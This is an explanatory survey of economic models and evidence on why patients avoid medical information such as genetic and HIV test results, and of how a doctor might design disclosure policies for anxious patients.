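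CancerNetwork reported on another of Lerman's samples, in which 90 of 282 people declined a test for mutations in BRCA1, one of those genes. Over the next six months, depression scores did not change significantly among people who learned they had a mutation, people who learned they did not, or people who had declined the test. The decliners could still have had reason to fear a bad result, because the people who chose the test may have been those best able to cope with one, as the model predicts.

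Refusals are still common. *Community-Based Hereditary Breast and Ovarian Cancer Family History Assessment and Genetic Testing* describes a program that offered free tests and counseling to high-risk Spanish-speaking women in California. Of the 93 who had not already had a test, 37 declined the test and 33 took it. The program lost the other 23, mostly because it could not reach them.

Those 23 women show why low uptake is a poor measure of avoidance. *Awareness, uptake, and determinants of germline genetic testing* cites evidence that only a third of at-risk relatives in families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer complete testing. But it also cites evidence that nearly a third of relatives of people with a cancer-related mutation never learn that they are at risk, and people can't avoid information that they don't know exists.

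Requiring people to give up money to refuse a test result gives a stricter measure of avoidance. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two types of herpes. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for type 1, and 16 percent did so for type 2, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious. Everyone who refused the type 1 result also refused the type 2 result.

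Thornton's *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (2008) used payments on a larger scale in rural Malawi. People who had already taken an HIV test had to visit a center to collect the result, and Thornton randomly varied how far away the center was and how much they would be paid for coming. J-PAL's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* gives the sample as 2,812 people from about 120 villages. Without a payment, 34 percent collected their results, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. According to Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, about 20 percent stayed away even though they would have been paid to come.

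| Information on offer | What refusing cost | Share who refused or did not collect |
|---|---|---|
| Breast and ovarian cancer genes, 1996 | No payment lost | 40% |
| Breast-cancer genes, 1998 | No payment lost | 43% |
| Colon cancer gene, 1999 | No payment lost | 57% |
| Breast-cancer genes, California | No payment lost | 40% |
| HIV result, Malawi | No payment lost | 66% |
| HIV result, Malawi | A payment | About 20% |
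| Herpes type 1 | $10 | 5% |
| Herpes type 2 | $10 | 16% |

The diseases and the people differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a study are safe. In Malawi, the smallest payment brought in about half of the people who would otherwise have stayed away. A patient with a concave φ might respond like this, but only if his fear barely outweighed the benefit of knowing. It seems more likely that many of these people found the trip inconvenient or kept putting it off, since someone who procrastinates needs only a small incentive to go.

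The information was useful to at least some participants, since sexually active people with HIV who learned their status were three times as likely to buy condoms two months later as those who did not. But the one-fifth of participants who turned down both the information and the money are more plausible examples of information avoidance than the two-thirds who did not come when they were offered no money.

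### Which patients stay away from the doctor?

Kőszegi's model describes a patient who can find out her diagnosis for free. Let s be the best health she can reach with that diagnosis. The wrong treatment lowers her health below s, and L is the average loss if she has to choose a treatment without knowing s. She stays away from the doctor if

φ(E[s] − L) > E[φ(s)].

Suppose that s is equally likely to be 0.6 + d or 0.6 − d, that L is 0.1d, and that φ(v) = √v. If d is 0.1, staying away gives her 0.768 and going gives her 0.772, so she goes. If d is 0.4, staying away gives her 0.748 and going gives her 0.724, so she stays away. The diagnosis would help her four times as much in the second case, but her fear grows faster than the benefit. Kőszegi's example is a woman who readily sees a doctor about an annoying inflammation but is too frightened to go when she finds a lump in her breast.

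Standard theory implies that people should be most eager to see a doctor when they have the most to gain. The evidence Kőszegi collected on delay fits this prediction poorly. A meta-analysis of 12 studies found that 34 percent of women with symptoms of breast cancer waited at least three months before seeking help. In one study, women whose symptoms were getting worse waited longer than those whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. In another, women who had a relative with breast cancer waited longer than those who did not.

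These findings come from surveys of people who eventually saw a doctor, so they leave out anyone who never went. Some of the women also thought their symptoms were harmless or hoped they would go away. Kőszegi presents the findings as motivation for the model and does not claim that they confirm its specific predictions. The model has only one decision, whether to learn, so it does not predict how long a frightened patient will wait before seeing a doctor.

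The model also predicts that anxiety should not stop anyone from taking precautions that neither require nor reveal a diagnosis, such as washing their hands, putting on sunscreen or wearing a hard hat. Similarly, in American survey data, people in poorer health have flu shots and cholesterol tests more often than healthier people, but go for breast, cervical or prostate cancer screening less often. A flu shot reveals no diagnosis, and high cholesterol is usually treatable. General neglect of one's health would not produce this difference, but the difference also fits any theory in which people fear a cancer diagnosis.

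Kőszegi also asks whether an anxious patient would choose a bad doctor in order to learn less. He proves that she would go either to the best doctor or to none, if φ is exponential, s is normally distributed, and the loss from a wrong treatment is proportional to the error. If a visit to a mediocre doctor is worth the fear, she also wants the extra accuracy of a slightly better one, because it adds only a little to what she learns.

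Without these conditions, concavity does not guarantee the result. The patient with φ(v) = √v who could be either healthy or sick preferred a test that missed almost half of cases. A study that found patients choosing less accurate tests would therefore count against Kőszegi's version of the model but not against every concave φ.

### Chosen optimism and Huntington disease

The most detailed field study concerns Huntington disease, a hereditary brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes death about 20 years later. Someone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show whether they did. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and counseling may double the price. There is no cure, but knowing the result could help people decide when to retire or whether to have children.

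Oster and colleagues used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not taken the test when they enrolled. About every nine months, participants answered questions and a neurological examiner looked for signs of the disease. Over ten years, about 7 percent took the test, about 5 percent before any signs appeared. When asked why they had not been tested, 60 percent said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason, while 20 percent named the financial cost and 8 percent the time. Testing was only slightly more common in Canada, where nobody risks losing public health insurance.

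A concave φ could explain why so few people wanted to know, but Oster and her colleagues rejected that explanation because the untested participants' beliefs and behavior did not fit Kőszegi's model. In the model, patients have accurate beliefs and choose the best action for those beliefs, and their fear affects only whether they seek information. Yet when examiners saw signs they considered certain evidence of the disease, untested participants put their own risk at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them said they had no risk. Untested people also retired, divorced and changed their finances at about the same rates as people who knew they did not have the mutation.

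Oster and colleagues instead adapted a theory of optimal expectations that Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published in 2005. In this theory, a person who has not taken the test can choose what to believe. Rosy beliefs make the wait more pleasant but lead to worse decisions. If the true risk is p and the chosen belief is π, the person picks π to maximise

δ·E[u | π] + E[u | p],

where δ is the weight on anticipation. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward under the chosen belief, and the second is what the person can really expect. The person must act on the chosen belief.

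Suppose that being healthy and planning for health is worth 1, being sick and planning for sickness is worth 0, and the wrong plan costs c in either case. A person who believes he is healthy gets δ while he waits and 1 − p − pc on average afterwards. If he takes the test, he gets (1 + δ)(1 − p). The test is therefore worth

(1 + δ)(1 − p) − [δ + 1 − p − pc] = p(c − δ).

With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, the test is worth 0.05 at even odds, compared with 0.45 if he did not care about anticipation, so a slight inconvenience could put him off. If δ is larger than c, he would refuse the test even if it were free and effortless. In this example, he keeps believing he is healthy until his true risk reaches about 92 percent.

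His feelings are linear in his beliefs, so he would not mind the test if he had to believe the truth anyway. He refuses it because he could no longer choose a comforting belief afterward. A patient with a concave φ refuses even though he knows his risk exactly. Evidence about what people believe before they refuse can therefore distinguish the two theories.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2016) corrected that evidence in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, a corrigendum to the earlier article, replacing the figure that compared perceived with actual risk. They had recorded participants' beliefs correctly but had miscalculated the actual risk, partly because of an error and partly because better data became available only later. In the original figure, people were too optimistic at every level of symptoms. In the corrected one, people with few symptoms judge their risk accurately,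 while those with more advanced symptoms are still too optimistic, but by less than the article had reported.

The correction strengthens the case for the concave φ. Most participants had few symptoms at most visits, and people in this group put their risk at around 40 percent on average. If that estimate was about right, they knew the odds and still did not take the test. Their behavior is also less puzzling than it first appeared, because someone with a 40 percent risk who has to plan for either health or illness should plan for health if both mistakes are equally bad. Whether an intermediate risk produces intermediate behavior across the group, as Oster and colleagues had expected, depends on how much people differ in the risk at which they would change their plans.

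The literal version of optimal expectations does not fit the participants well, because it implies that anyone below the critical level of risk believes he has no risk at all, and few participants believed that. Chosen optimism is most useful for explaining the beliefs of participants with advanced symptoms, which a concave φ cannot explain.

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, give another reason for this group's optimism. The disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. In studies they review, patients overestimated their own abilities but rated other people's accurately. Another study followed people who already knew they had the mutation. Of those who developed visible symptoms, half were unaware of them at first, and the unaware half were less likely to report depression.

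Optimism that people choose should end after a positive result, but optimism caused by brain damage can continue. Klinowski and Paulsen also point out that the share of participants who reported no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms, whereas in the theory of optimal expectations that share cannot rise with risk.

Oster and colleagues had argued against impaired awareness as an explanation for the optimism because people with too few symptoms to be confused were also optimistic. The corrigendum removes much of the basis for that argument. But impaired awareness cannot explain why healthy people avoid the test, since they have no damage, and it should not affect people who refuse tests for HIV or cancer genes.

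### Wishful thinking

People without brain damage can also deceive themselves, and they can do so without weighing comfort against later mistakes. Jan Engelmann and co-authors asked participants to identify patterns, some of which signaled a possible electric shock. Participants were less likely to identify those patterns correctly. Golman and colleagues cite a related experiment in which people revised their beliefs about their own ability more after good news than after bad.

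Someone with a concave φ declines new information but correctly interprets what he already has, whereas a wishful thinker misinterprets the evidence he has, even when he is offered nothing new. An experimenter can therefore detect wishful thinking by showing everyone the same evidence and asking what they conclude from it.

Wishful thinking may even make people less afraid of tests, because a patient who can explain away a bad result has less reason to avoid it. Such a patient should mind an ambiguous test less than a conclusive one. Oster and colleagues similarly suggest that, under optimal expectations, a less accurate test might be more attractive because it leaves some room for comforting beliefs. A concave φ can also produce a preference for less accurate tests, so observing that preference would not distinguish these theories from one with a concave φ.

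Oster and colleagues also compared their optimal expectations model with Guy Mayraz's theory of wishful thinking and found little in the Huntington data to distinguish the two. They preferred their own model because Mayraz's theory needs higher costs of testing to explain why so few people take the test, and has trouble explaining why many take it after they know they are ill.

Neither theory allows people to be needlessly pessimistic. Yet *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* reports that nine people said they had taken ordinary slips, such as dropping their keys, as symptoms. One was almost certain of having the disease. Five had trouble accepting a normal result. These people had all chosen to take the test, so we can't infer from them what most people at risk believe, but their accounts show that fear can make people too pessimistic.

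### Testing near certainty

Some patterns that Oster and colleagues took as support for optimal expectations also fit a concave φ. In their data, people were more likely to take the test if examiners had seen stronger signs of the disease, or if the signs had recently worsened. In optimal expectations, the value of the test is p(c − δ), which rises with risk when c is larger than δ.

Suppose φ is concave, with φ(v) = √v, v is 1 for a healthy person and 0.2 for a sick one, and no treatment exists. The emotional harm of a conclusive test is φ(v) without the test minus the average φ(v) with it.

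| Risk of having the disease | Emotional cost of the test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.051 |
| 60% | 0.053 |
| 90% | 0.027 |
| 95% | 0.015 |

As the risk of illness rises above about 60 percent, the expected emotional harm from taking the test falls, because a person who is nearly sure that he is ill has little hope left to lose. Worsening symptoms could therefore lead someone with a concave φ to take the test as well.

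In the model, people with a low risk have less to fear from a test but also less use for it, so they are not necessarily more likely to take it. As people at risk of Huntington disease grow older without symptoms, their risk falls from 49 percent in their late twenties to 4 percent in their late fifties, but Oster and colleagues found that testing did not vary systematically with age. This finding therefore does not help distinguish the model from its rivals.

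Many people take the test once they already know they are ill. Among participants who acknowledged symptoms, 30 percent had taken it, and in another data set, 75 percent of people who noticed symptoms while still untested later took the test. A result that a patient is already certain of cannot change v, so it does him no emotional harm, and he may need proof for a disability claim. Optimal expectations gives much the same explanation, since a patient who is certain has no comforting belief left to protect. Standard theory has more trouble explaining the delay, because if the test is worth taking for proof, a person could have taken it earlier and used the result for planning as well.

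### Does news make people think about the disease?

Russell Golman and George Loewenstein explain avoidance by the attention that news attracts. In their theory, a belief affects a person's feelings only to the extent that he thinks about it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* writes utility as u(π, w), where π stands for beliefs and w for the attention a person gives to each question. Before hearing the answer to a question, he has beliefs π⁰ and attention w⁰. If he hears answer A, these become πᴬ and wᴬ. His desire for the answer is

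D = Σ π⁰(A)·u(πᴬ, wᴬ) − u(π⁰, w⁰),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If he has decisions to make, u also includes the benefit of the best choice. He wants the answer if D is positive and avoids it if D is negative.

In a simplified example, a patient's utility is −w·p, where p is the probability that he has a disease and w is the attention he pays to it. Because this is linear in p, he would be indifferent to a test result he couldn't act on if w never changed. Suppose that p is 0.5 and w is 1, and that any result would raise w to 1.5. Without the test his utility is −0.5. With it his expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75, so he refuses. If p were instead the probability of winning a prize and his utility were w·p, the same increase in attention would make him want the news. In the full theory, surprising answers also attract more attention than expected ones, and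 people dislike uncertainty about questions on their minds.

This theory and a concave φ predict different choices when attention changes but the odds do not. If a television program about the disease raised the patient's attention to 1.5 before he decided, the test could no longer make him think about the disease more, and he would stop avoiding the test. Under a concave φ, the program would not change his decision, because v is the same as before.

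*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* tested this idea with riddles and with people's results on a test they had taken. People wanted the answer more if the question had come up recently, and wanted their own results more if they expected good news. An everywhere-concave φ cannot explain any desire for useless news. A more flexible φ can explain why people seek news when their prospects are good and avoid it when their prospects are bad, but not why it mattered how recently the question had come up, or why people want the answer to a riddle when they have no use for it.

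Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Distraction made people more willing to wait for news about electric shocks, and people who could keep an invented disease out of mind behaved differently from those who could not. The model could explain these results only if the curvature of φ depended on how busy or forgetful people were.

Field evidence is less clear. Women with a relative who has had breast cancer probably think about the disease more than other women. Under Golman and Loewenstein's theory, they should be keener to see a doctor about a symptom, because they are more curious and a diagnosis can increase their attention less. Yet in the study Kőszegi cites, they waited longer. Golman and Loewenstein could answer that these women also expected worse news. The theory can accommodate either result unless both attention and expectations are measured.

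People avoided the result for the more serious type of herpes more often, but this finding doesn't help to choose between theories either. A concave φ implies it because the possible results are further apart. The optimal expectations theory implies it because the comforting belief is worth more, and the attention theory implies it because the disease is more unpleasant to think about.

### Do patients dislike getting news in pieces?

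In the theories discussed so far, people may object to any news, including a complete answer. In 2010 David Dillenberger published a theory of people who do not care whether they learn everything now or everything later, but dislike learning it in pieces. He linked this dislike to the certainty effect, the tendency to value a sure outcome more than expected utility theory allows.

Disappointment can produce both. Suppose a person gives double weight to any outcome that falls short of what the lottery is worth to him. A chance p of winning a prize worth 1 is then worth p/(2 − p), which is 0.333 at even odds. It is worth the same if he learns the result immediately. Now suppose a first message moves his chance of winning to 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability, and he learns the result later. His chance is then worth either 0.6 or 0.143. The worse message disappoints him and gets double weight,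 so before any message the lottery is worth (0.6 + 2 × 0.143)/3 = 0.295. It is worth less than 0.333 because learning in two steps exposes him to disappointment twice.

Marianne Andries and Valentin Haddad applied a similar idea to investors in 2020. An investor who checks her savings every day sees many small losses that would cancel out over a year. In their model she looks rarely, and less often when prices are low or volatile. The model fits the investors who stop looking at their portfolios when the market is down, but a φ that is concave at low values of v could also explain their behavior.

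Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a related theory in 2009, in which people feel gains and losses whenever their beliefs about the future change. If a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, learning the result of an even gamble for a prize worth 1 costs

½ × 0.5 − ½ × 2 × 0.5 = −0.25

on average. Learning it in the two steps above costs 0.125 for the first and 0.1875 for the second, or 0.3125 altogether.

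Kőszegi and Rabin also allow news about the distant future to matter less than news about the present. If early news has a weight of 0.8, full news at date 1 lowers expected utility by 0.20, waiting until date 2 lowers it by 0.25, and partial news at date 1 followed by the rest at date 2 lowers it by 0.2875. The person then prefers full early news to no early news, and no early news to partial early news. A distortion function that is convex in some ranges and concave in others can reproduce this ranking at even odds. With φ(0) = 0, φ(0.25) = 0.1, φ(0.5) = 0.45, φ(0.75) = 0.6 and φ(1) = 1, full news has a value of 0.5, no news 0.45 and the partial news 0.35. But no φ can describe the people in Dillenberger's theory, because anyone who is indifferent to the timing of full news at every prior has a linear φ, and so is indifferent to partial news too.

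These theories have trouble explaining why people at risk of Huntington disease refuse the test. Those who refuse will still find out gradually, because each year without symptoms is slightly good news and each stumble may be bad news. Someone who dislikes gradual news should want a conclusive test that settles the question in one day, yet about 93 percent of the participants did not take it.

Two possible replies explain the refusals by inattention or impatience, not by dislike of gradual news. People may ignore slow changes in their health and so not experience them as news, or they may discount the future and so prefer to feel the pain of bad news later.

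These theories are better suited to tests that leave people uncertain. A positive result for a breast-cancer gene shows a high risk of cancer but not whether or when it will develop. If people refused tests mainly because they dislike partial news, they should refuse these tests more often than conclusive ones. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates that show the opposite. Among people with a family history, about 60 percent are tested for breast and ovarian cancer, compared with under 10 percent for Huntington disease. However, people can also do more to prevent cancer, which may explain some of the difference.

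Laboratory evidence that people dislike gradual news is mixed too. In Zimmermann's 2015 experiment with three dice, about 31 percent of subjects chose one throw a day, roughly the share expected if they chose among the three options at random. Someone who disliked gradual news and did not care about its timing would never choose that option. In Gul and his colleagues' experiment with boxes, most students with a strict preference chose gradual news when only one box held a prize.

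The theory of Kőszegi and Rabin also cannot explain why most participants in the Michigan experiments preferred positively skewed signals to their mirror images.

### Expecting to be disappointed

In research on learning, *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) suggests that people and machines choose goals they expect to turn out better than predicted. In this account, people avoid information because they expect the news to be worse than predicted.

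Let V̂(s) be a person's estimate of the value of situation s. If he receives reward R and moves to situation s′, his prediction error is

R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where γ discounts the future. When we add up the discounted prediction errors from now on, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. What remains is V(s) − V̂(s), the true expected value minus the estimate. A person who overestimates his prospects will on average be disappointed, so he avoids news. A person who underestimates them will on average be pleasantly surprised, and seeks it.

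Gershman cites two findings in support. Eil and Rao's subjects tended to avoid their full results after disappointing feedback, and people at risk of Huntington disease underestimated their risk and avoided the test. Gershman also uses pessimism to explain why pigeons in a 1974 experiment preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that gave it every time, as long as colored lights showed in advance whether the food was coming. The people who mistook ordinary clumsiness for a sign of Huntington disease and then took the test would also fit this account.

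It is unclear how a person could act on this kind of error, because if he knew that his estimate was too high, he could lower it. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule never expects to be disappointed on average. Gershman's calculation holds the estimate fixed while the person decides, so it suits people who learn slowly from experience better than people who reason about probabilities.

The Huntington evidence is also weaker than it was when Gershman's source first appeared. According to the corrigendum, people with few symptoms judged their risk about right. If so, their expected prediction error was close to zero and they should have been nearly indifferent to the test. A small drawback might have put them off, but most participants said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

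Researchers could test this more directly by telling people their exact risk, checking that they believed it, and then offering them a conclusive test. In Gershman's account, accurate beliefs would remove the reason to refuse. They would also remove it in optimal expectations if people could not convince themselves that their risk was lower. In the psychological expected utility model, someone with a concave φ would still refuse.

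## How should a doctor inform a patient who avoids information?

A doctor often decides what to tell her patient, when to tell him and how plainly. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008) point out in *Emotions in physician agency* that health economists long concentrated on the doctor's superior knowledge and only recently considered the patient's emotions. In models that include these emotions, a doctor can inform her patient badly even when she wants exactly what he wants.

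### Why a kind doctor is hard to believe

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect his utility. They show that a utility function based, as usual, on people's observed choices cannot answer the question. They therefore combine psychological expected utility with the theory of psychological games.

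Suppose a doctor has seen the test result of the earlier patient with φ(v) = √v, who is equally likely to be healthy or sick and has no treatment available if he is sick. She can prove to him what the result says. He would rather not know, so she would like to spare him. But if the result is good, telling him raises his utility from 0.7746 to 1, so she tells him. He knows she would, so he takes her silence to mean the result is bad and learns the truth whether or not she tells him.

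In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi attributes this full-disclosure result to Caplin and Leahy, who proved it for two possible states, and extends it to a continuous range. A doctor with the best possible news reveals it, so silence would imply something worse. A doctor with the next-best news therefore reveals it too, and so on down to the worst. The argument fails if the doctor may not have a result yet, because her silence could then mean either bad news or no news. In that case she reveals good news and withholds bad news, though she may still disclose news so bad that the patient would make a serious mistake without it.

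Doctors also rely on judgments that they cannot prove. Suppose the best health a patient can attain, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He should keep his current lifestyle if s is above 0.5 and change it if s is below 0.5. The wrong choice lowers his health by twice the distance between s and 0.5. The doctor knows s but can only recommend one of the two choices. She and the patient both put a weight w on his present feelings and 1 − w on his later health. His present feelings equal the health he expects.

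If he believed that she always recommended the right course, she would be tempted to mislead him. At s = 0.49, wrongly telling him to carry on would cost him only 0.02 in health, but he would expect 0.75 instead of 0.25. She therefore tells some people who should change to carry on, and patients learn to allow for this. In equilibrium she switches at the level of s where

w × (gain in feelings) = (1 − w) × (loss of health).

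With w = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| | Always the right advice | The kind doctor's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a change if s is below | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Health expected after "change" | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Health expected after "carry on" | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Average health | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Both recommendations now make the patient feel worse than they would if they came from a doctor who ignored his feelings. "Carry on" reassures him much less, and "change" now means that things are really bad. His expectations are correct on average, so when his average health falls, he also feels worse on average. The damage is greater when his feelings are stronger. With w = 0.2, the doctor would switch recommendations at about 0.44, and the patient would lose almost nothing.

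This patient's feelings are linear in his beliefs, so he would never avoid information himself. All the harm comes from the doctor's attempt to protect him, and it disappears if she can commit to recommending a change whenever s is below 0.5. Kőszegi suggests that professional guidelines may partly commit her to this, but patients consult experts precisely for the cases that are hard to describe in advance. He also finds that it can help if patients know less about medicine. A patient who has heard that only people with very bad results go to hospital will feel terrible when his doctor sends him there, which makes her reluctant to send him.

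### Designs that hold something back

A doctor or health authority that can commit to a rule can build some deliberate vagueness into it. Caplin and Eliaz (2003), in *AIDS Policy and Psychology*, designed such a rule for HIV testing. In their model, three people don't know whether they are infected. Each can take a test, and those who test negative receive a certificate. Two of the three may then become sexual partners. Without fear, there is an equilibrium in which everyone takes the test and people pair up only with partners of the same status, so the virus stops spreading. If people are frightened enough of knowing for certain that they are infected, nobody takes the test and infections continue.

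Caplin and Eliaz propose giving certificates to only some of the healthy. Suppose one person in ten is infected, a match is worth 1 and infection is a loss of 8. Under their formula, two-thirds of the people who test negative then get certificates. Someone without one has a 25 percent chance of being infected, whereas they would certainly be infected if everyone who tested negative got one. A 25 percent chance still deters partners, even those without certificates themselves. Their added risk of infection is 0.75 × 0.25, an average loss of 1.5, which outweighs the match. Only certified people find partners, so there are no new infections, and people take the test because they need the certificate.

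The scheme works if fear rises mostly as infection becomes nearly certain, so that a one-in-four chance is much easier to bear than a positive result. However, it leaves a third of the healthy people anxious and without a partner. A more elaborate version certifies people in pairs with the same status, including infected pairs, so a match can always take place. But it needs everyone's results at once, and it fails if anyone's status becomes known.

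Other economists have changed the test itself. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, study the best test for an anxious patient, which may reveal only part of the truth. The patient who refused a conclusive test but would accept one that missed some cases would most prefer a test that detected 54 percent of cases. A doctor who cared only about the patient's health would choose, among tests of that kind, one that detected about 97 percent, the highest rate the patient would accept.

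In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) analyse persuasion more generally when people have unusual preferences about information. It is easy to prove that a well-meaning doctor who can commit never needs to do more than recommend an action to a patient with a concave φ. Suppose two messages would both lead him to accept treatment. If she merges them, treatment is still his best choice and his average continuation utility is unchanged. But his beliefs are less spread out, which he prefers because φ is concave.

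### Two uncertainties and two chances to speak

In these designs, someone makes the information about whether a person is ill less precise. The doctor in Chen's model cannot do this, because the test is free and always right, and she and the patient both see the result. She can only choose what to tell him about how he would fare if he were sick and went untreated.

The patient is healthy with probability α. If he is sick, his chance of ending up healthy without treatment is either p_H, the better prognosis, or p_L, the worse one. Treatment raises the chance to p_T, which is higher than both, but costs him c in money or pain. He can't have treatment without the test. His prognosis is independent of whether he is sick, and at first neither he nor the doctor knows it. Let μ be the probability he assigns to the better prognosis, so that his untreated chance is

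p(μ) = μ·p_H + (1 − μ)·p_L.

The doctor commits in advance to a rule for what she will tell the patient. She may send him one message before he decides whether to take the test, and another after he gets a bad result or refuses the test. She wants only to maximise his chance of ending up healthy.

The rule has to satisfy two constraints. A patient who learns that he is sick accepts treatment if

p_T − c ≥ p(μ),

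which means that he must be pessimistic enough about going without it. To decide about the test, he compares two values. If he would hold belief μ after a bad result, taking the test is worth

T(μ) = α + (1 − α)·φ(max{p_T − c, p(μ)}).

If he refuses and then holds belief μ, his utility is

R(μ) = φ(α + (1 − α)·p(μ)).

The patient takes the test if the average of T over the messages that may follow a bad result is at least the average of R over the messages that may follow a refusal.

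Since φ is concave, R is concave too, so news about the patient's prognosis lowers the average of R. The doctor can therefore make refusal as unattractive as possible by threatening to tell the patient his exact prognosis if he refuses.

The doctor's two constraints conflict. Bad news about the prognosis persuades a sick patient to accept treatment, but the prospect of hearing it may keep him from finding out that he is sick.

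### When a warning works

The policy that suits a patient depends on how he reacts to the worse prognosis. Chen calls him fear-reactive if T(0) is at least R(0), meaning that he takes the test when he is sure of the worse prognosis, and fear-avoidant if he refuses it with the same belief. The condition on T(0) and R(0) is the testing threshold from the simpler version of the patient's problem, with his untreated chance set at its lowest.

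Suppose a patient with φ(v) = √v is healthy with probability 0.5. If he is sick, his chance of recovery is 0.98 with treatment and either 0 or 0.95 without it. He puts the probability of the better prognosis at 0.9. If treatment costs 0.50, it leaves him with 0.48 and he is fear-reactive, with T(0) = 0.846 and R(0) = 0.707.

If the doctor revealed the prognosis before the test, the patient would have a 10 percent chance of learning that it was the worse one. He would then take the test and accept treatment if he was sick. If it was the better one, he would refuse the test, because treatment would be of no use to him. By her own standard, the doctor can do better by giving a vaguer warning to everyone with the worse prognosis and to 11 percent of those with the better one. A patient who hears this warning puts the probability of the better prognosis at just under 0.50, which is low enough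 for him to take the test and accept treatment. The share of sick patients who get treatment rises from 10 to 20 percent.

The doctor warns the patient before the test and adds nothing afterwards. Chen proves that the doctor loses nothing by warning a fear-reactive patient this early. Any such patient whom a later warning would have persuaded to accept treatment still takes the test when warned first. A patient who skips the test after an early warning would have declined treatment anyway, so his health is no worse for skipping it.

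But the additional treatment is hard to defend from the patient's side. Everyone who gets it because of the vaguer warning has a 95 percent chance without treatment. They give up 0.50 to raise that chance to 98 percent, and the doctor counts the improvement but not the 0.50 they lose.

### When the patient needs a promise of comfort

If the harshness of treatment instead subtracts 0.82 and everything else stays the same, treatment still gives a sick patient a 98 percent chance of recovery but leaves him with only 0.16. The patient is then fear-avoidant, because T(0) is 0.700 and R(0) is 0.707. He becomes fear-avoidant once the subtraction exceeds about 0.81.

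What the doctor tells the patient before the test is not enough to persuade him to take it. If she makes him pessimistic enough to want treatment, he is too frightened to take the test. If she leaves him more hopeful, he wouldn't accept treatment, so the test could only take away an uncertainty he prefers to keep. She can still influence him by committing to what she will tell him after a bad result.

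The table compares four promises when he puts the probability of the better prognosis at 0.9. Refusing and then receiving full disclosure is worth 0.9594 to him.

| What he will hear after a bad result | Treated, per 1,000 sick patients | Value of taking the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9623 |
| A blurred good message, or the worst news | 82 | 0.9594 |
| The exact prognosis | 100 | 0.9586 |
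| A warning that also reaches some with the better prognosis | 120 | 0.9528 |

With full disclosure, the patient narrowly refuses the test. With silence, he would take it, but nobody would then want treatment, so the test would save no one. The blurred message reveals more than silence and less than full disclosure. Of 1,000 sick patients, 900 have the better prognosis and 100 the worse. The doctor gives the good message to all of the 900 and to 18 of the 100. Each patient who hears it believes, correctly, that he has the better prognosis with a probability of about 0.98. The other 82 learn that they have the worse prognosis and accept treatment.

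The blurring helps because φ is steep at low values of v and flatter at high ones. Utility rises from √0.16 = 0.40 to about 0.965 for each of the 18, but falls only from 0.975 to 0.965 for each of the 900. The 18 gain a little more in total than the 900 lose. Since the patient doesn't know which group he is in, the promise raises the value of the test by just enough to make him indifferent. Chen assumes that an indifferent patient does what the doctor prefers.

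The doctor keeps the good message as reliable as the patient will allow, because every additional person she comforts has the worse prognosis and goes untreated. Chen calls this policy committed comfort, and uses the term "information greenhouse" for any policy that rewards a patient with comforting information for taking a step the doctor wants.

A fear-avoidant patient is easier to persuade when he is more hopeful, up to a point, because the message he most fears becomes less likely. The doctor then does not need to blur the good message as much. But if the patient is almost sure of the better prognosis, he has too little to gain from the test, and no promise will persuade him. In this example, some promise will persuade him if the probability he gives the better prognosis is between about 0.43 and 0.998.

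The doctor's statements before the test play a supporting role by moving patients' beliefs into the range where comfort works best, here roughly 0.44 to 0.83. She sometimes tells very pessimistic patients that they have the worse prognosis, so that those who hear nothing become more hopeful. Very optimistic patients are sometimes told that they have the better one. For patients who start at 0.9, this extra step adds less than one treated patient per 1,000 who are sick.

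Comfort can be the best policy only if the patient's reluctance comes from his feelings. Chen also analyses a patient with a linear φ for whom testing is a physical burden, such as a painful procedure. Vagueness about the worst news doesn't help this patient, and a warning before the test is again the best policy whenever any policy can persuade him.

### Why the doctor must be unable to change her mind

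Once the fear-avoidant patient takes the test and learns that he is sick, the doctor no longer has a reason to comfort him. Her best message is the warning in the last row of the table. She would give it to all 100 patients with the worse prognosis and about 20 of the 900 with the better one, and everyone she warned would accept treatment. The patient foresees this, values the test at 0.9528 and refuses it. Chen proves that without commitment, no fear-avoidant patient takes the test.

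Kőszegi's doctor and Chen's both need to commit to how they will inform patients. Without that commitment, Kőszegi's doctor, who cares about her patient's feelings, reassures too many people, while Chen's, who cares only about health, would frighten too many. A real doctor may feel both temptations, so a patient who doubts her promise may not know whether she will be too reassuring or too alarming.

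Chen compares the doctor's rule to a standard operating procedure for the consultation. The rule could work without the doctor's discretion, since a device could choose the message based on the prognosis without showing her the prognosis. Caplin and Eliaz similarly suggest using a machine, because a caring official who found that three people were all healthy would want to certify them all, which would spoil the scheme.

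A doctor who warns a patient before the test does not need this kind of commitment. Once a fear-reactive patient has heard the warning and taken the test, the doctor wants to say nothing more, as she planned.

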